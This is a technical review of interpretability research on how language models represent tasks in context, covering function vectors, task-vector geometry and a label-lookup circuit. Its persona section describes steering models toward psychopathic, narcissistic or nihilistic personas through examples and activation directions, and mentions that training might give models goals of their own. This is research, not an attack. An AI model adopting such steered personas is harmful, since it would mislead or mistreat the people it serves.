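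### Instructions or answers

A function vector must do more than raise the probability of suitable answers, such as the names of capital cities, because the same vector produces different answers for different input words. Todd and colleagues also found that the vector loses most of its effect when they add it in the late layers. A vector that only made certain output words more likely should still work there, so the model apparently needs the later layers to carry out the task.

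They also passed the vectors through the model's output layer, which converts them into probabilities for every token. The vector for plurals gave plural nouns, such as "cards" and "phones", but the one for French gave nonsense. They then built new vectors to match the 100 most likely tokens of each original. The rebuilt vector for antonyms reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. The rebuilt vector for capitals kept more of the effect, with 58.1% accuracy compared with 83.2%.

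Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to produce a vector for another task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "name the capital of the first country in the list", subtracted the one for "copy the first item" and added the one for "copy the last item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for the vector extracted directly from that task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. This suggests that the model can represent which word to use separately from what to do with it. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% for ten examples.

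Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared what vectors can make a model do with what the output layer can read from the model's intermediate states, using 12 tasks and six models with seven to nine billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each vector was the difference between average states with and without examples. Nadaf counted a task as steerable if steering gave more than 10% accuracy, and as readable if, at some layer of the unsteered model, the correct token ranked in the top ten for more than 10% of the inputs. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were steerable and readable, 10 were steerable but not readable, and 3 were readable but not steerable. For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, while the best reading at any layer was 5.6%. A small neural network trained to read the states recovered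 the answers in five of the ten cases that were steerable but not readable.

The size of this gap is doubtful. The best reading for capitals came from layer 32, the model's last, where the method nearly reproduces the model's own next-token prediction. The prompts included "The capital of {X} is", after which a model of this size should rank the right city highly. Nadaf also counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the reading was scored only on the answer's first token at one position, so part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. And because every prompt already named the task, steering may have helped the model answer in the expected form without changing its choice of rule.

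Independently of this comparison, Nadaf also found that even vectors with over 90% steering accuracy, such as those for plurals and the past tense, gave mostly unrelated tokens when passed through the output layer. On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers for any input. This measure is stricter than the one used by Hendel and colleagues, who found words like "English" and "translate" in the vectors for translation. Such words describe the task but aren't answers to it. Both results fit the view that the vector specifies an operation that later layers carry out.

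### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads and function-vector heads both use the examples in a prompt, but larger models depend more on function-vector heads for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads from these models barely reduces few-shot accuracy as long as the strongest function-vector heads remain. When they removed function-vector heads and kept the top 2% of induction heads, accuracy still fell substantially. The difference in importance grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

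Yin and Steinhardt identified the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so the result does not come from choosing heads to suit the test tasks. The comparison still somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they chose those heads for improving few-shot answers but chose induction heads for where they attend in a repeated string of random tokens.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate groups. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on the induction test than 90–95% of all heads. Their development may explain this. In versions of seven models saved during training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had started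 as strong induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, while no function-vector heads turned into induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are an intermediate step in forming function-vector heads. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, which fits this idea, but some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads. A direct test, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work, would suppress induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

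### How single examples add up

The original method averages over many prompts, which hides how the examples in a single prompt combine. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the 2024 regression experiments) extracted a separate function vector from each prompt. They studied ten tasks in six Gemma and Llama models, though most of their main results come from Gemma-2 2B.

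They first blocked attention so that the last token could read only example i and the new word, which gave a vector v_i for that example alone. They then tested whether these vectors add up to the vector v of the full prompt:

v ≈ Σ w_i v_i, with the sum over all examples i.

The weights w_i depended only on an example's place in the prompt and were the same for a whole batch of prompts. The fit was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction) and at least 87.5% of the variance explained. A head's output is always a weighted average, but its attention weights depend on the whole prompt, so fixed weights could easily have fitted badly. Injecting the weighted sum recovered most of the full vector's effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples and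 acts like a single representative example.

Function-vector heads can give more attention to the examples that identify the task most clearly, which wastes less evidence than weighting all examples equally. For example, "let → let" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", while "make → made" fits only the past-tense task. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which ambiguous examples like "let → let" outnumbered clear ones like "make → made" by about two to one. They ran these prompts through the intact model and through a version in which the examples could not attend to each other. In past-tense prompts with ten examples, three of them clear, the clear examples received 61% of the function-vector heads' attention in the intact model. In the restricted version, they received 32%, which is about what equal weighting would give them.

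The examples could improve the vector by changing where the heads look or by changing what they copy. A head matches a query vector at the reading position against the keys, and then copies a third vector, the value. Wang and colleagues took the queries and keys from one version of the model and the values from the other, in all four combinations. Let F(q, v) be the accuracy after injecting the resulting vector, where q is 1 if the queries and keys come from the intact model and 0 if they come from the restricted one, and v is the same for the values. The contribution of the queries and keys is then

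½ [F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½ [F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)].

Suppose accuracy is 0.40 when neither the queries and keys nor the values are intact, 0.60 when only the queries and keys are, 0.45 when only the values are, and 0.70 when both are. The queries and keys then account for 0.225 of the 0.30 improvement, and the values for 0.075. In the real measurements, the queries and keys usually contributed more too, while the effect of the values varied from helpful to harmful. The examples therefore improve the vector mainly by directing attention.

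In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's query with one computed after examples from an unrelated task. On most ambiguous tasks, this shifted attention from the clear examples to the ambiguous ones and lowered accuracy. Changing only the new word mostly reduced the total attention the examples received. The exception was capitalisation, where the new word mattered more. The comparison isn't quite even, because replacing all the examples changes far more of the prompt than replacing one word.

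These experiments come closest to showing how a language model weighs its evidence, but the weights are on examples rather than rules. In four of the five ambiguous tasks, the ambiguous examples were those whose answer repeated the input word, such as "menu → menu" in translation into French. An attention head that responded more to pairs of different words would attend to the clear examples without comparing any rules. The fifth task avoids this problem. It asks for Japanese translations, some of which are also correct in Chinese, so the answer differs from the input word in both clear and ambiguous examples.

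### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

To classify an input, a model has to work out which labels are possible and which one fits. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, split task vectors into two corresponding parts, which they call task recognition and task learning. "Learning" here means choosing among the labels, which is narrower than estimating an unfamiliar task.

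Every token has a vector in the output layer, and a residual stream that points along it makes that token more likely. For labels such as "positive" and "negative", the recognition direction is the sum of the labels' output vectors. The learning direction is the correct label's output vector minus the average of the others. Horiba and colleagues projected the task vector onto these directions and kept the remainder as a third part:

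task vector = recognition part + learning part + remainder.

Horiba and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with one to nine billion parameters on four tasks, including judging film reviews and sorting news by topic. On the two tasks with two labels, they added each part separately. The recognition part changed how strongly the model preferred the labels to all other words and hardly affected its choice between them. The learning part changed that choice, but also affected the preference for labels over other words. Both directions come from the labels' output vectors, so the method partly guarantees effects of this kind. Horiba and colleagues accept that they have not isolated the internal processes behind recognition and learning.

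They also searched for better strengths for the first two parts, from zero to twice the original, and checked the results on 500 new inputs per task. For Llama 3.2 1B on film reviews, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 82.8% when the vector came from examples, and from 11.2% to 79.6% when it came from a written instruction. With two labels, a starting accuracy of 11.2% means the model mostly answered with something other than a label. Random directions also improved the vectors, and did nearly as well for vectors from examples.

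Accuracy was often high when the learning part was small. Horiba and colleagues add the same vector for every input, so the vector can't contain the answer for a particular review. The model must work out the answer from the review itself, and the vector may only need to make the labels more likely than other words. This agrees with Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors often contain information about the type of answer.

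### Prompts that mix tasks

When the examples in a prompt come from several tasks, a model can divide its prediction among them instead of committing to one. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on such prompts. In one, the examples were sums with the answers in digits, English, French or Spanish, 20 of each in random order. For "91 + 83", Llama-3 gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. In all four sets of tasks they tried, every model gave noticeable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. The split was not equal. GPT-3.5, for instance, gave much more probability to naming a country's capital than to naming its continent or capitalising its name.

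Xiong and colleagues describe the model's output as an average of the outputs for each task, weighted by the task's probability given the prompt. Although this resembles Bayesian model averaging, the weights don't behave like a posterior over single tasks. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters to return one character of an eight-character string, keeping the character's position the same within each training prompt. When they later mixed examples for the second and sixth characters, the output probabilities roughly followed the proportions of the mixture.

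A Bayesian selector that expected one task per prompt would put practically all its weight on the majority task. Suppose each task gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other task's answer 0.001. With 12 examples of one task and 8 of the other, the four extra examples favour the first task by a factor of 990⁴, or about a trillion to one. If the selector instead assumed that each example's task was drawn separately, with all proportions equally likely in advance, it would give the first task a probability of 13/22, or 0.59. The trained network's forecasts resemble this second calculation, even though no training prompt mixed tasks. Summing log-probabilities and estimating a blend of lags differ in the same way.

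Adding up example vectors could produce this behaviour. In Llama-3 8B, the vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the separate tasks, at positions that depended on the mixture. When Xiong and colleagues inserted a weighted average of two task vectors, the model assigned probability to both tasks' answers. But it also assigned more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with a real mixed prompt, and its probabilities followed the mixture's proportions less closely. Averaged task vectors are therefore only part of the explanation.

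The model's choice of task becomes firmer once it writes the first token of an answer, and it usually continues with a single task. Bayes' rule also predicts this, because a first token such as "one" is strong evidence that the answer is in English words rather than digits.

### The missing comparison

Inserting a vector shows that a model's later layers will carry out the task it encodes, but not how the earlier layers arrived at that task. Hendel and colleagues say that they do not explain how the model forms the vector. Todd and colleagues' method doesn't explain it either, because it averages attention head outputs from prompts that the model answers correctly, where the model has already chosen the task.

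Xiong and colleagues constructed a seven-layer transformer that applies every task it knows to each example's input and measures how far each result is from the given answer. It marks the tasks that match, averages each task's marks over the examples, and uses the averages to weight the tasks' predictions. This proves that a transformer can score its alternatives explicitly, but no one has shown that a language model does so. A language model might instead recognise features of the examples, such as a change of language, and never apply the tasks it doesn't choose.

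Activation patching could help distinguish these possibilities. If the model scores each task, then changing "make → made" to "make → make" should raise an internal score for copying before the function vector forms. Patching that score into a run with the original examples should then shift the vector towards copying. Researchers would first have to find such scores, for instance by interpreting the vector as a set of posterior weights over known tasks. Prompts with arbitrary labels pose a further problem because the model has no stored task for a vector to select.

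## Weighing known tasks and personas inside the hidden state

When a prompt leaves the task uncertain, a model's task vector could encode a single best guess or a weight for every task the model has learned. If those weights matched the posterior, researchers could observe how the network compares rules. Gibson and colleagues found a hint of this in networks that had memorised Markov chains, where the task vector was well suited to identifying the chain.

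In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for such weights directly. They trained small transformers on three kinds of data: rolls of biased six-sided dice, noisy linear regression with six inputs, and Markov chains with six states. In the first experiments, each network had only three tasks, such as three dice. Each unlabeled sequence came from one of them, so the exact posterior was easy to calculate.

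### Three tasks as the corners of a triangle

Yan and colleagues study the residual-stream vector at one position after one layer, which they call the hidden state, h_t. They define the task vector of task k as a centred average:

θ_k = (average of h_t over sequences from task k) − μ_t, for large t,

where μ_t is the average over all the tasks at the same position. On long sequences, the prompt has identified the task, so θ_k shows where the hidden state ends up when the task is k. The centring makes the task vectors add up to zero.

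Their main claim concerns shorter prompts, which leave the task uncertain. The hidden state should then be approximately

h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ β_k θ_k + ν(s_t), with the sum over all tasks k.

The last term depends only on the current token, s_t. The weights β_k are nonnegative and sum to one, and are claimed to track the posterior probabilities of the tasks.

With three tasks, the task vectors are the corners of a triangle. Equal weights put the hidden state at the centre, and certainty about one task puts it at that task's corner. Suppose die A shows a six with probability 0.6, die B with 0.3 and die C with 0.1. The posterior then moves through the triangle as follows.

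| Rolls so far | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Chance that the next roll is a six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Six | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Six, six | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Six, six, other | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The two sixes move the state towards A's corner, and the third roll moves it part of the way back.

### How well the triangle fits

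On all three kinds of data, the task and the current token together explained more than 91% of the variation in the hidden state at the end of the sequences. The two contributions were additive in most layers, except at the end of the network. In the last two of the Markov network's six layers, combinations of task and token accounted for 42% and 51% of the explained variation. Those layers mostly hold the forecast for the next token, so the separate task part is clearest in the middle of the network.

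To test the weights, Yan and colleagues found the point in the triangle closest to each hidden state and compared its weights with the exact posterior. In a middle layer of the Markov network, the weights explained 98% of the variance in the posterior on held-out data, and the largest weight belonged to the most probable task essentially every time. When they replaced the task vectors with random vectors of the same length, these figures fell to 16% and 72%.

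The weighted sum also explained 90% of the variance in the hidden state. But the same formula with random vectors explained 58%, presumably because much of the fit comes from the position and token terms. A good fit to the hidden state is therefore weaker evidence than the match with the posterior.

The corners can be found without the researchers' labels. Once the hidden states were corrected for the current token, a clustering method sorted them into three groups, each containing sequences from a single task. The resulting task vectors worked as well as the averages computed using the labels.

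### Setting the weights by hand

A network could have such a triangle in its hidden state without using it. To test this, Yan and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state that lies in the triangle's plane with a random point in the triangle, leaving the rest unchanged. They then compared the network's forecast with the Bayesian average for the weights that point represents.

The forecasts moved most of the way to the target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target fell from 0.11 to 0.03 on dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 on Markov chains. On regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

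This test also helps distinguish blending tasks from picking one. On Markov chains, using only the task with the largest chosen weight left a divergence of 0.092, versus 0.062 for the blend. The difference was largest in the middle of the triangle, where no task dominates. So the later layers can act on a mixture of tasks, as Bayesian model averaging requires.

Yan and colleagues also checked that the individual corners matter by repeating the test with vectors that span the same plane but point to the wrong tasks. Swapping two corners left a divergence of 0.143, and moving every corner to another task left 0.198, close to the 0.233 without steering. These vectors worked less well than the correct ones, so the direction of the push within the plane matters.

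They proved that two further layers are enough to turn the weights into the Bayesian forecast. The first has one unit for every pair of task i and token j, which computes

max(0, β_i + [1 if the current token is j, otherwise 0] − 1).

If task i has weight 0.7, its unit for the current token outputs 0.7 and its units for all other tokens output 0. Each unit's output is multiplied by the stored forecast for its task and token, and the sum of these products is the average forecast, weighted by the posterior. The second layer takes logarithms, which the usual output softmax turns back into probabilities. With three tasks and six tokens, the first of these layers needs only 18 units. The proof shows that a transformer could use the weights this way, but Yan and colleagues did not look for these units in their trained networks.

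The steering results are causal evidence that later layers read a blend of tasks from this part of the hidden state. They do not show how earlier layers compute the right blend. In the lag and parent circuits, specific attention heads compare the candidates and add up the evidence. Yan and colleagues studied only hidden states, so their method does not identify which components do this here.

### Unfamiliar tasks use other directions

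A triangle of three tasks has only two dimensions, but an arbitrary six-sided die has five free probabilities. The hidden state of a network that can forecast any die from its rolls therefore has to leave the triangle's plane. Yan and colleagues proved a theorem that gives a minimum distance from the plane when the forecasts are accurate and the network's later layers don't magnify small differences too strongly. The theorem does not specify the direction.

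In the experiments, three common tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 rare tasks shared the other 10%. The trained networks were then tested on new tasks from the same random source. When training included many rare tasks, the hidden states for new tasks were almost perpendicular to the plane of the three common tasks.

This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space of 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The researchers got better evidence by suppressing parts of the hidden state. In one intervention they suppressed the plane of the common tasks, and in the other a few perpendicular directions chosen because they mattered for forecasting the rare tasks. The table gives the loss of performance as a percentage of the benefit the network normally gets from the prompt.

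| Data | Plane suppressed: common tasks | Plane suppressed: new tasks | Perpendicular directions suppressed: common tasks | Perpendicular directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Each intervention damaged one kind of task and largely spared the other, a pattern known as a double dissociation. Suppressing random perpendicular directions caused a loss of only 2–3%. Some figures exceed 100% because the researchers subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the component, which reverses it instead of just removing it. The pattern held when they repeated the experiment on dice and Markov chains with new random data.

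The search for the second set of directions excluded the task plane from the start, so the table can't show that the important directions are perpendicular to it. Yan and colleagues therefore ran another search on Markov chains without this restriction. Early in training, the directions that mattered most for new chains overlapped with the task plane five to nine times as much as random ones would. By the end of training, the overlap in the middle layers had fallen to chance.

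The separation is incomplete. The position of a new chain's hidden state within the task plane still reflected the chain's transition statistics, so the network also represents which common chains the new one resembles. In the later layers, the perpendicular directions mainly encoded the statistics the network needs to estimate a new task. For dice, these were the frequencies of the faces so far, and for Markov chains, how often each state had followed the current one.

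Unlike Park and colleagues' networks, these networks seem to rely on different strategies for familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The difference in training could explain this. Park and colleagues drew every sequence from a list of equally common chains. In Yan and colleagues' data, a tenth of the sequences came from tasks that could each be too rare to memorise, so a network that recognised the common tasks and estimated the others would have a lower training loss. The interventions show that the networks have both abilities, but not what makes them rely on one or the other for a given prompt.

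### Where the account fails

The account depends on the assumption that the task and the current token are enough to describe the hidden state once the prompt is long. Yan and colleagues give a counterexample in which each task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, placed one at a time among random digits. The next bracket depends on the brackets before it, however far back they are.

The trained network's hidden state held more than the number of brackets still open, though that count would be a natural summary. The network distinguished strings such as "(())(" and "()()(", which both leave one bracket open. The count left 58–84% of the variation in the hidden state unexplained, depending on the layer, while the full sequence of earlier brackets left only 2–4% unexplained. From the last layer, a small classifier could tell with 98.6% accuracy which of 35 possible seven-bracket beginnings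 the network had been given.

The hidden state therefore keeps changing with the history instead of settling near one point for each task. One can still average the hidden states for each task, but the average no longer describes a state that the network reaches, so it doesn't meet the definition of a task vector.

The account fails on the bracket strings because no fixed number of recent tokens contains the information the network has kept. Long memory alone does not cause the failure. Yan and colleagues also tested Markov chains in which the next token depends on up to ten previous tokens, and the account largely held when they described the hidden state by the task and that many recent tokens instead of just one. Ordinary text also has nested structure, and they leave open which natural tasks have a compact summary.

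### Word tasks in twelve language models

They then looked for the triangle in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French. Each task vector was the average hidden state at the point where the model has to answer, after 20 examples. For comparison, they made up unnatural tasks, such as giving a word's first letter, repeating the word, or spelling the right answer backwards.

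In each model, they chose the layer where the familiar tasks fitted best, which was 41% to 71% of the way through. To see whether the weights identify the task, they used the vectors of five tasks and checked which vector got the largest weight.

| Examples in the prompt | How often the largest weight named the right task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18–32% |
| 4 | at least 97% |
| 20 | 100% |

Guessing would give 20%. After 20 examples, the right task had an average weight of 0.94 to 0.96, so the hidden state was close to that task's corner. On the unnatural tasks, the largest weight was only 0.37 to 0.51, and most of the hidden state's variation lay outside the space of the task vectors.

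Gemma-3-4B was the exception, because its hidden states seemed to lie partly within the task space whatever the prompt contained. The space explained 70% of the variation for familiar tasks and 41% for unnatural ones, but it also explained 38% for ordinary sentences with no task. Much of the overlap must therefore come from something that all its hidden states share. Subtracting this baseline leaves 32% for familiar tasks and about 4% for unnatural ones, which looks more like the other models. But the paths of the unnatural tasks also strayed from the centre of the triangle, unlike in the other 11 models, and Yan and colleagues do not explain why.

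The results fit the account only loosely, because nobody knows the true posterior for such prompts. The weights may also adjust more slowly than the posterior. A single pair such as "house: maison" would make an ideal observer nearly certain which of five known tasks applied, yet after one example the weights were close to chance.

The unnatural tasks are also a weaker test in language models than in the small networks, where the researchers knew which tasks the network had trained on. A language model may well have learned to repeat a word or give its first letter, and such a task could fall outside the space because its vector was not among the 12. Leaving a familiar task out of the 12 and measuring where its hidden states fall would show how much such omissions affect the result. All of this evidence is observational, since Yan and colleagues did not change the weights in any of the language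 models.

### Examples and steering as two ways to select a persona

The latent task behind a prompt can also be a persona, a character with its own opinions and way of speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, talking with an AI assistant is much like talking with a character in a story. The summary of Anthropic's persona selection model expresses doubts about how complete this account is, since later training might also give models goals of their own, and models might become less like personas as that training gets longer.

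Some evidence suggests that the characters come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested four personas by steering saved versions of OLMo-3 7B. The persona directions appeared early in pretraining and remained effective throughout.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model moves from its usual persona to another one. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the target personas included psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each example in the prompt asked whether a statement was something the model would say, followed by the yes or no that fitted the persona. The researchers varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and measured the probability the model gave to the persona's answer on a new question. "Yes" fitted the persona for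 half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general tendency to agree could not produce a high score.

They also steered the model at one layer with a persona direction, using a positive or negative strength m. The direction was the difference between the average hidden states for contrasting yes and no answers.

Their model of the combined effect starts from Bayes' rule. The posterior log-odds of the persona are its prior log-odds plus the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering adds a further shift that doesn't depend on the prompt:

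log-odds = b + a · m + γ · N^(1−α).

Here b is the log-odds without examples or steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, N is the number of examples, and γ sets the strength of their evidence. The probability of the persona's answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)).

The exponent departs from the simplest Bayesian account, in which evidence from independent, equally strong examples grows in proportion to N. Earlier measurements showed that language models learn more slowly from later examples, and α describes this slowdown.

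The persona takes over when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = (−(b + a · m) / γ)^(1/(1−α)).

The table shows how the terms combine to give the probability of the persona's answer, using the illustrative values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With these values, N examples add √N nats.

| Examples | Steering against the persona (a · m = −2) | No steering | Steering towards it (a · m = 2) |
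|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Without steering, the switch comes at 36 examples. The same amount of steering brings it forward to 16 or delays it to 64, depending on the direction. The log-odds change smoothly throughout, but the probability stays near zero until close to the switch, then rises quickly. A small change in steering near that point can therefore change the model's behaviour greatly.

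### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each persona, using 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths. To test the fit, they left out a few neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted switch points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. For the similarly sized Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the switch-point correlations were 0.91 and 0.97. The formula also fitted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

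The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for personas the model already leaned towards, such as one interested in science. It was 0.96 for a task with permuted sentiment labels, which involved no persona.

Most of these tests check the formula at steering strengths between those used to fit it, with constants fitted to the same persona. None of the tests checks whether the formula can predict the switch for a new persona. The fitted probabilities are also averages over 100 prompts, so the formula may describe individual prompts less well.

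The formula fails when steering is too strong. In Llama-3.1-8B, it held for steering strengths of about −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. With much stronger steering, answers drifted towards chance even after many examples, although the formula predicts near-certainty. In Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

Both the examples and the steering are interventions, so their effects on the answers are causal. The experiments give less support to the idea that steering changes a prior. Prior and evidence add in log-odds, so the formula would be the same if steering were treated as extra evidence. "Prior" here means only that the shift is the same for every prompt.

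A model might also follow the formula without any Bayesian computation. If the later layers turned the hidden state into an answer through a weighted sum and a sigmoid (the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into a probability), adding any fixed vector to the state would shift the log-odds by a fixed amount. The close fit shows that the two influences on the log-odds add together over a wide range, but the model computing a posterior is only one possible explanation.

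### Reading the persona from the hidden state

Bigelow and colleagues inferred the log-odds from the model's answers. Yan and colleagues looked for the same information in the hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of their prompts listed statements in the voice of one of three personas (psychopathy, an interest in science, or agreeableness) and ended with "Another statement about myself:". They built each task vector from prompts with 128 statements, then measured the weights in new prompts of different lengths. The table gives the results for psychopathy.

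| Statements in the prompt | Weight on psychopathy | Share of variation within the triangle's plane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 128 | 0.95 | 72% |

The starting weight of 1/3 follows from the method, because all three personas share the same empty prompt. The rise to 0.95 is a real result. The other two personas ended at similar weights of 1.04 and 0.90, where a value above 1 is possible because the fit did not restrict weights to between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same rise.

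After only a few statements, the weights describe only a small part of the hidden state. They also rise more slowly than one would expect of a posterior. After four statements, an ideal reader choosing among a psychopath, a science enthusiast and an agreeable person would usually be confident, but the weight on psychopathy was still 0.50.

Prompts that mix two personas provide a sharper test. Yan and colleagues used prompts of 32 statements and varied how many were psychopathic and how many were about science. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathic statements (correlation 0.985). They present this as evidence that the hidden state can represent graded beliefs.

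But a posterior over single personas should jump from one persona to the other near an even split. It assumes a single source, so it would put nearly all its weight on the majority, as with the mixed prompts of Xiong and colleagues. The weight should rise in a nearly straight line if the model estimated the proportions of a mixture or simply averaged the statements' vectors.

The personas separated most clearly after layer 6 in Llama and after the first layer in Qwen, which also suggests a simple mechanism. Yan and colleagues note that one attention layer can compute a pooled summary of the statements. Statements about science use different words from statements about manipulating people, so a summary of the vocabulary might be enough to separate them that early.

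The weights do correlate with the model's answers. In a version with Bigelow and colleagues' yes-or-no questions and five personas, the correlation between the weight on the prompt's persona and the log-odds of that persona's answers was 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen. But both quantities rise as the prompt gets longer, so a high correlation would be likely even if the model did not use the weights to answer.

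Yan and colleagues have not yet steered a language model with these persona vectors. A direct test would be to set the hidden state to a chosen point in the persona triangle, as they did with the dice, and check whether the answers change to match.

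## Looking up arbitrary labels in mid-sized language models

A function vector selects a task the model learned in training, but some prompts define a new task. Suppose each line of a prompt contains a short sentence, an arrow and an arbitrary label, which is "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The last line is "I would not go back to that place" and ends at the arrow. Nothing in training links "bar" to complaints, so the model has to find the link in the prompt. It also has to determine whether to copy a label at all, because an arrow in ordinary text rarely follows a list of labelled examples.

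Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced both choices in Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, base language models with three to four billion parameters. Most of their prompts had 4, 6 or 12 examples from two classes. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. On twelve-example prompts with invented labels, Qwen's margin averaged 0.68 nats, so the right label was about twice as likely as the wrong one.

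Most experiments used pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one sentence, the labels or the query. Patching a single internal value from one prompt into the other showed how much of the difference in margin that value accounted for.

### A class and a label at the same token

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) had already outlined the mechanism in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. In Llama 3 and Falcon models, the label tokens hold information about both the label and the sentence before it, and later heads copy from the label tokens whose sentences resemble the query. When they cut the attention from the final position to the labels in Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell by about 10 points from 68.6%. This was still above the 50.7% the model reached without examples, so some information reached the final position by other routes.

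Gao and Gao showed that the keys carry the class and determine where heads attend, while the values carry the label that the heads copy. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 of Qwen accounted for 86% of the effect. In the eight heads that distinguish the classes most sharply, patching the values moved the margin 2.16 nats towards the swapped answer, while patching the keys moved it 0.56 nats the other way.

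They then left the labels alone and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, which lowered the margin by 2.87 nats on prompts with six examples. This time the keys of the same eight heads accounted for 0.55 nats of the drop, while their values slightly raised the margin. A different sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the keys carry the class and little else that affects the answer.

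About twenty "writer heads" in layers 10–23 put the class in the keys. Each attends from a label token back to its sentence and adds a direction that encodes the class. Together they account for 64–92% of the effect under patching, but removing six of them did no more harm than removing six random heads. The function is evidently spread across many heads, and the evidence for which heads write the class is weaker than the evidence that the keys contain it.

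The lookup fails when the model has no usable representation of the class. For example, it never worked for labels that depended on a word's third letter, however many examples the prompt contained. On prompts with a parity rule, Gao and Gao added the missing class direction by hand at the label tokens and the query, and accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The later parts of the circuit can therefore use the class direction as a key even when the model did not produce it.

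### The softmax law

Two heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen encode the query's class at the final arrow. When Gao and Gao replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt whose query belonged to the other class, the two heads accounted for 40% of the change in margin. About ninety "reader heads" in the upper layers compare this code with the keys and copy the labels whose class matches. They work like induction heads, but match a class instead of a token.

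Readers can also attend to the first position of the prompt. Many attention heads send their attention there when they have nothing to copy, so researchers call it an attention sink. If every matching label has the attention score L, every non-matching label the score 0 and the sink the score S, the share of attention on matching labels is

m = n · exp(L) / (n · exp(L) + (N − n) + r + exp(S)).

Here N is the number of labels in the examples, n is the number that match the query's class, and r is the combined weight of all other positions before normalisation.

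Suppose 6 of 12 labels match, L is 2 and r is 5. With a sink score of 3, the matching labels contribute 44.3 units out of 75.4. Raising the sink score to 6 leaves their contribution unchanged but increases the total to 458.8.

| Sink score | Matching labels | Non-matching labels | Other positions | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 8% | 7% | 27% |
| 6 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 88% |

In both rows, a matching label gets 7.4 times as much attention as a non-matching one. The match determines which label the head copies, and the sink's score determines how strongly the head copies it.

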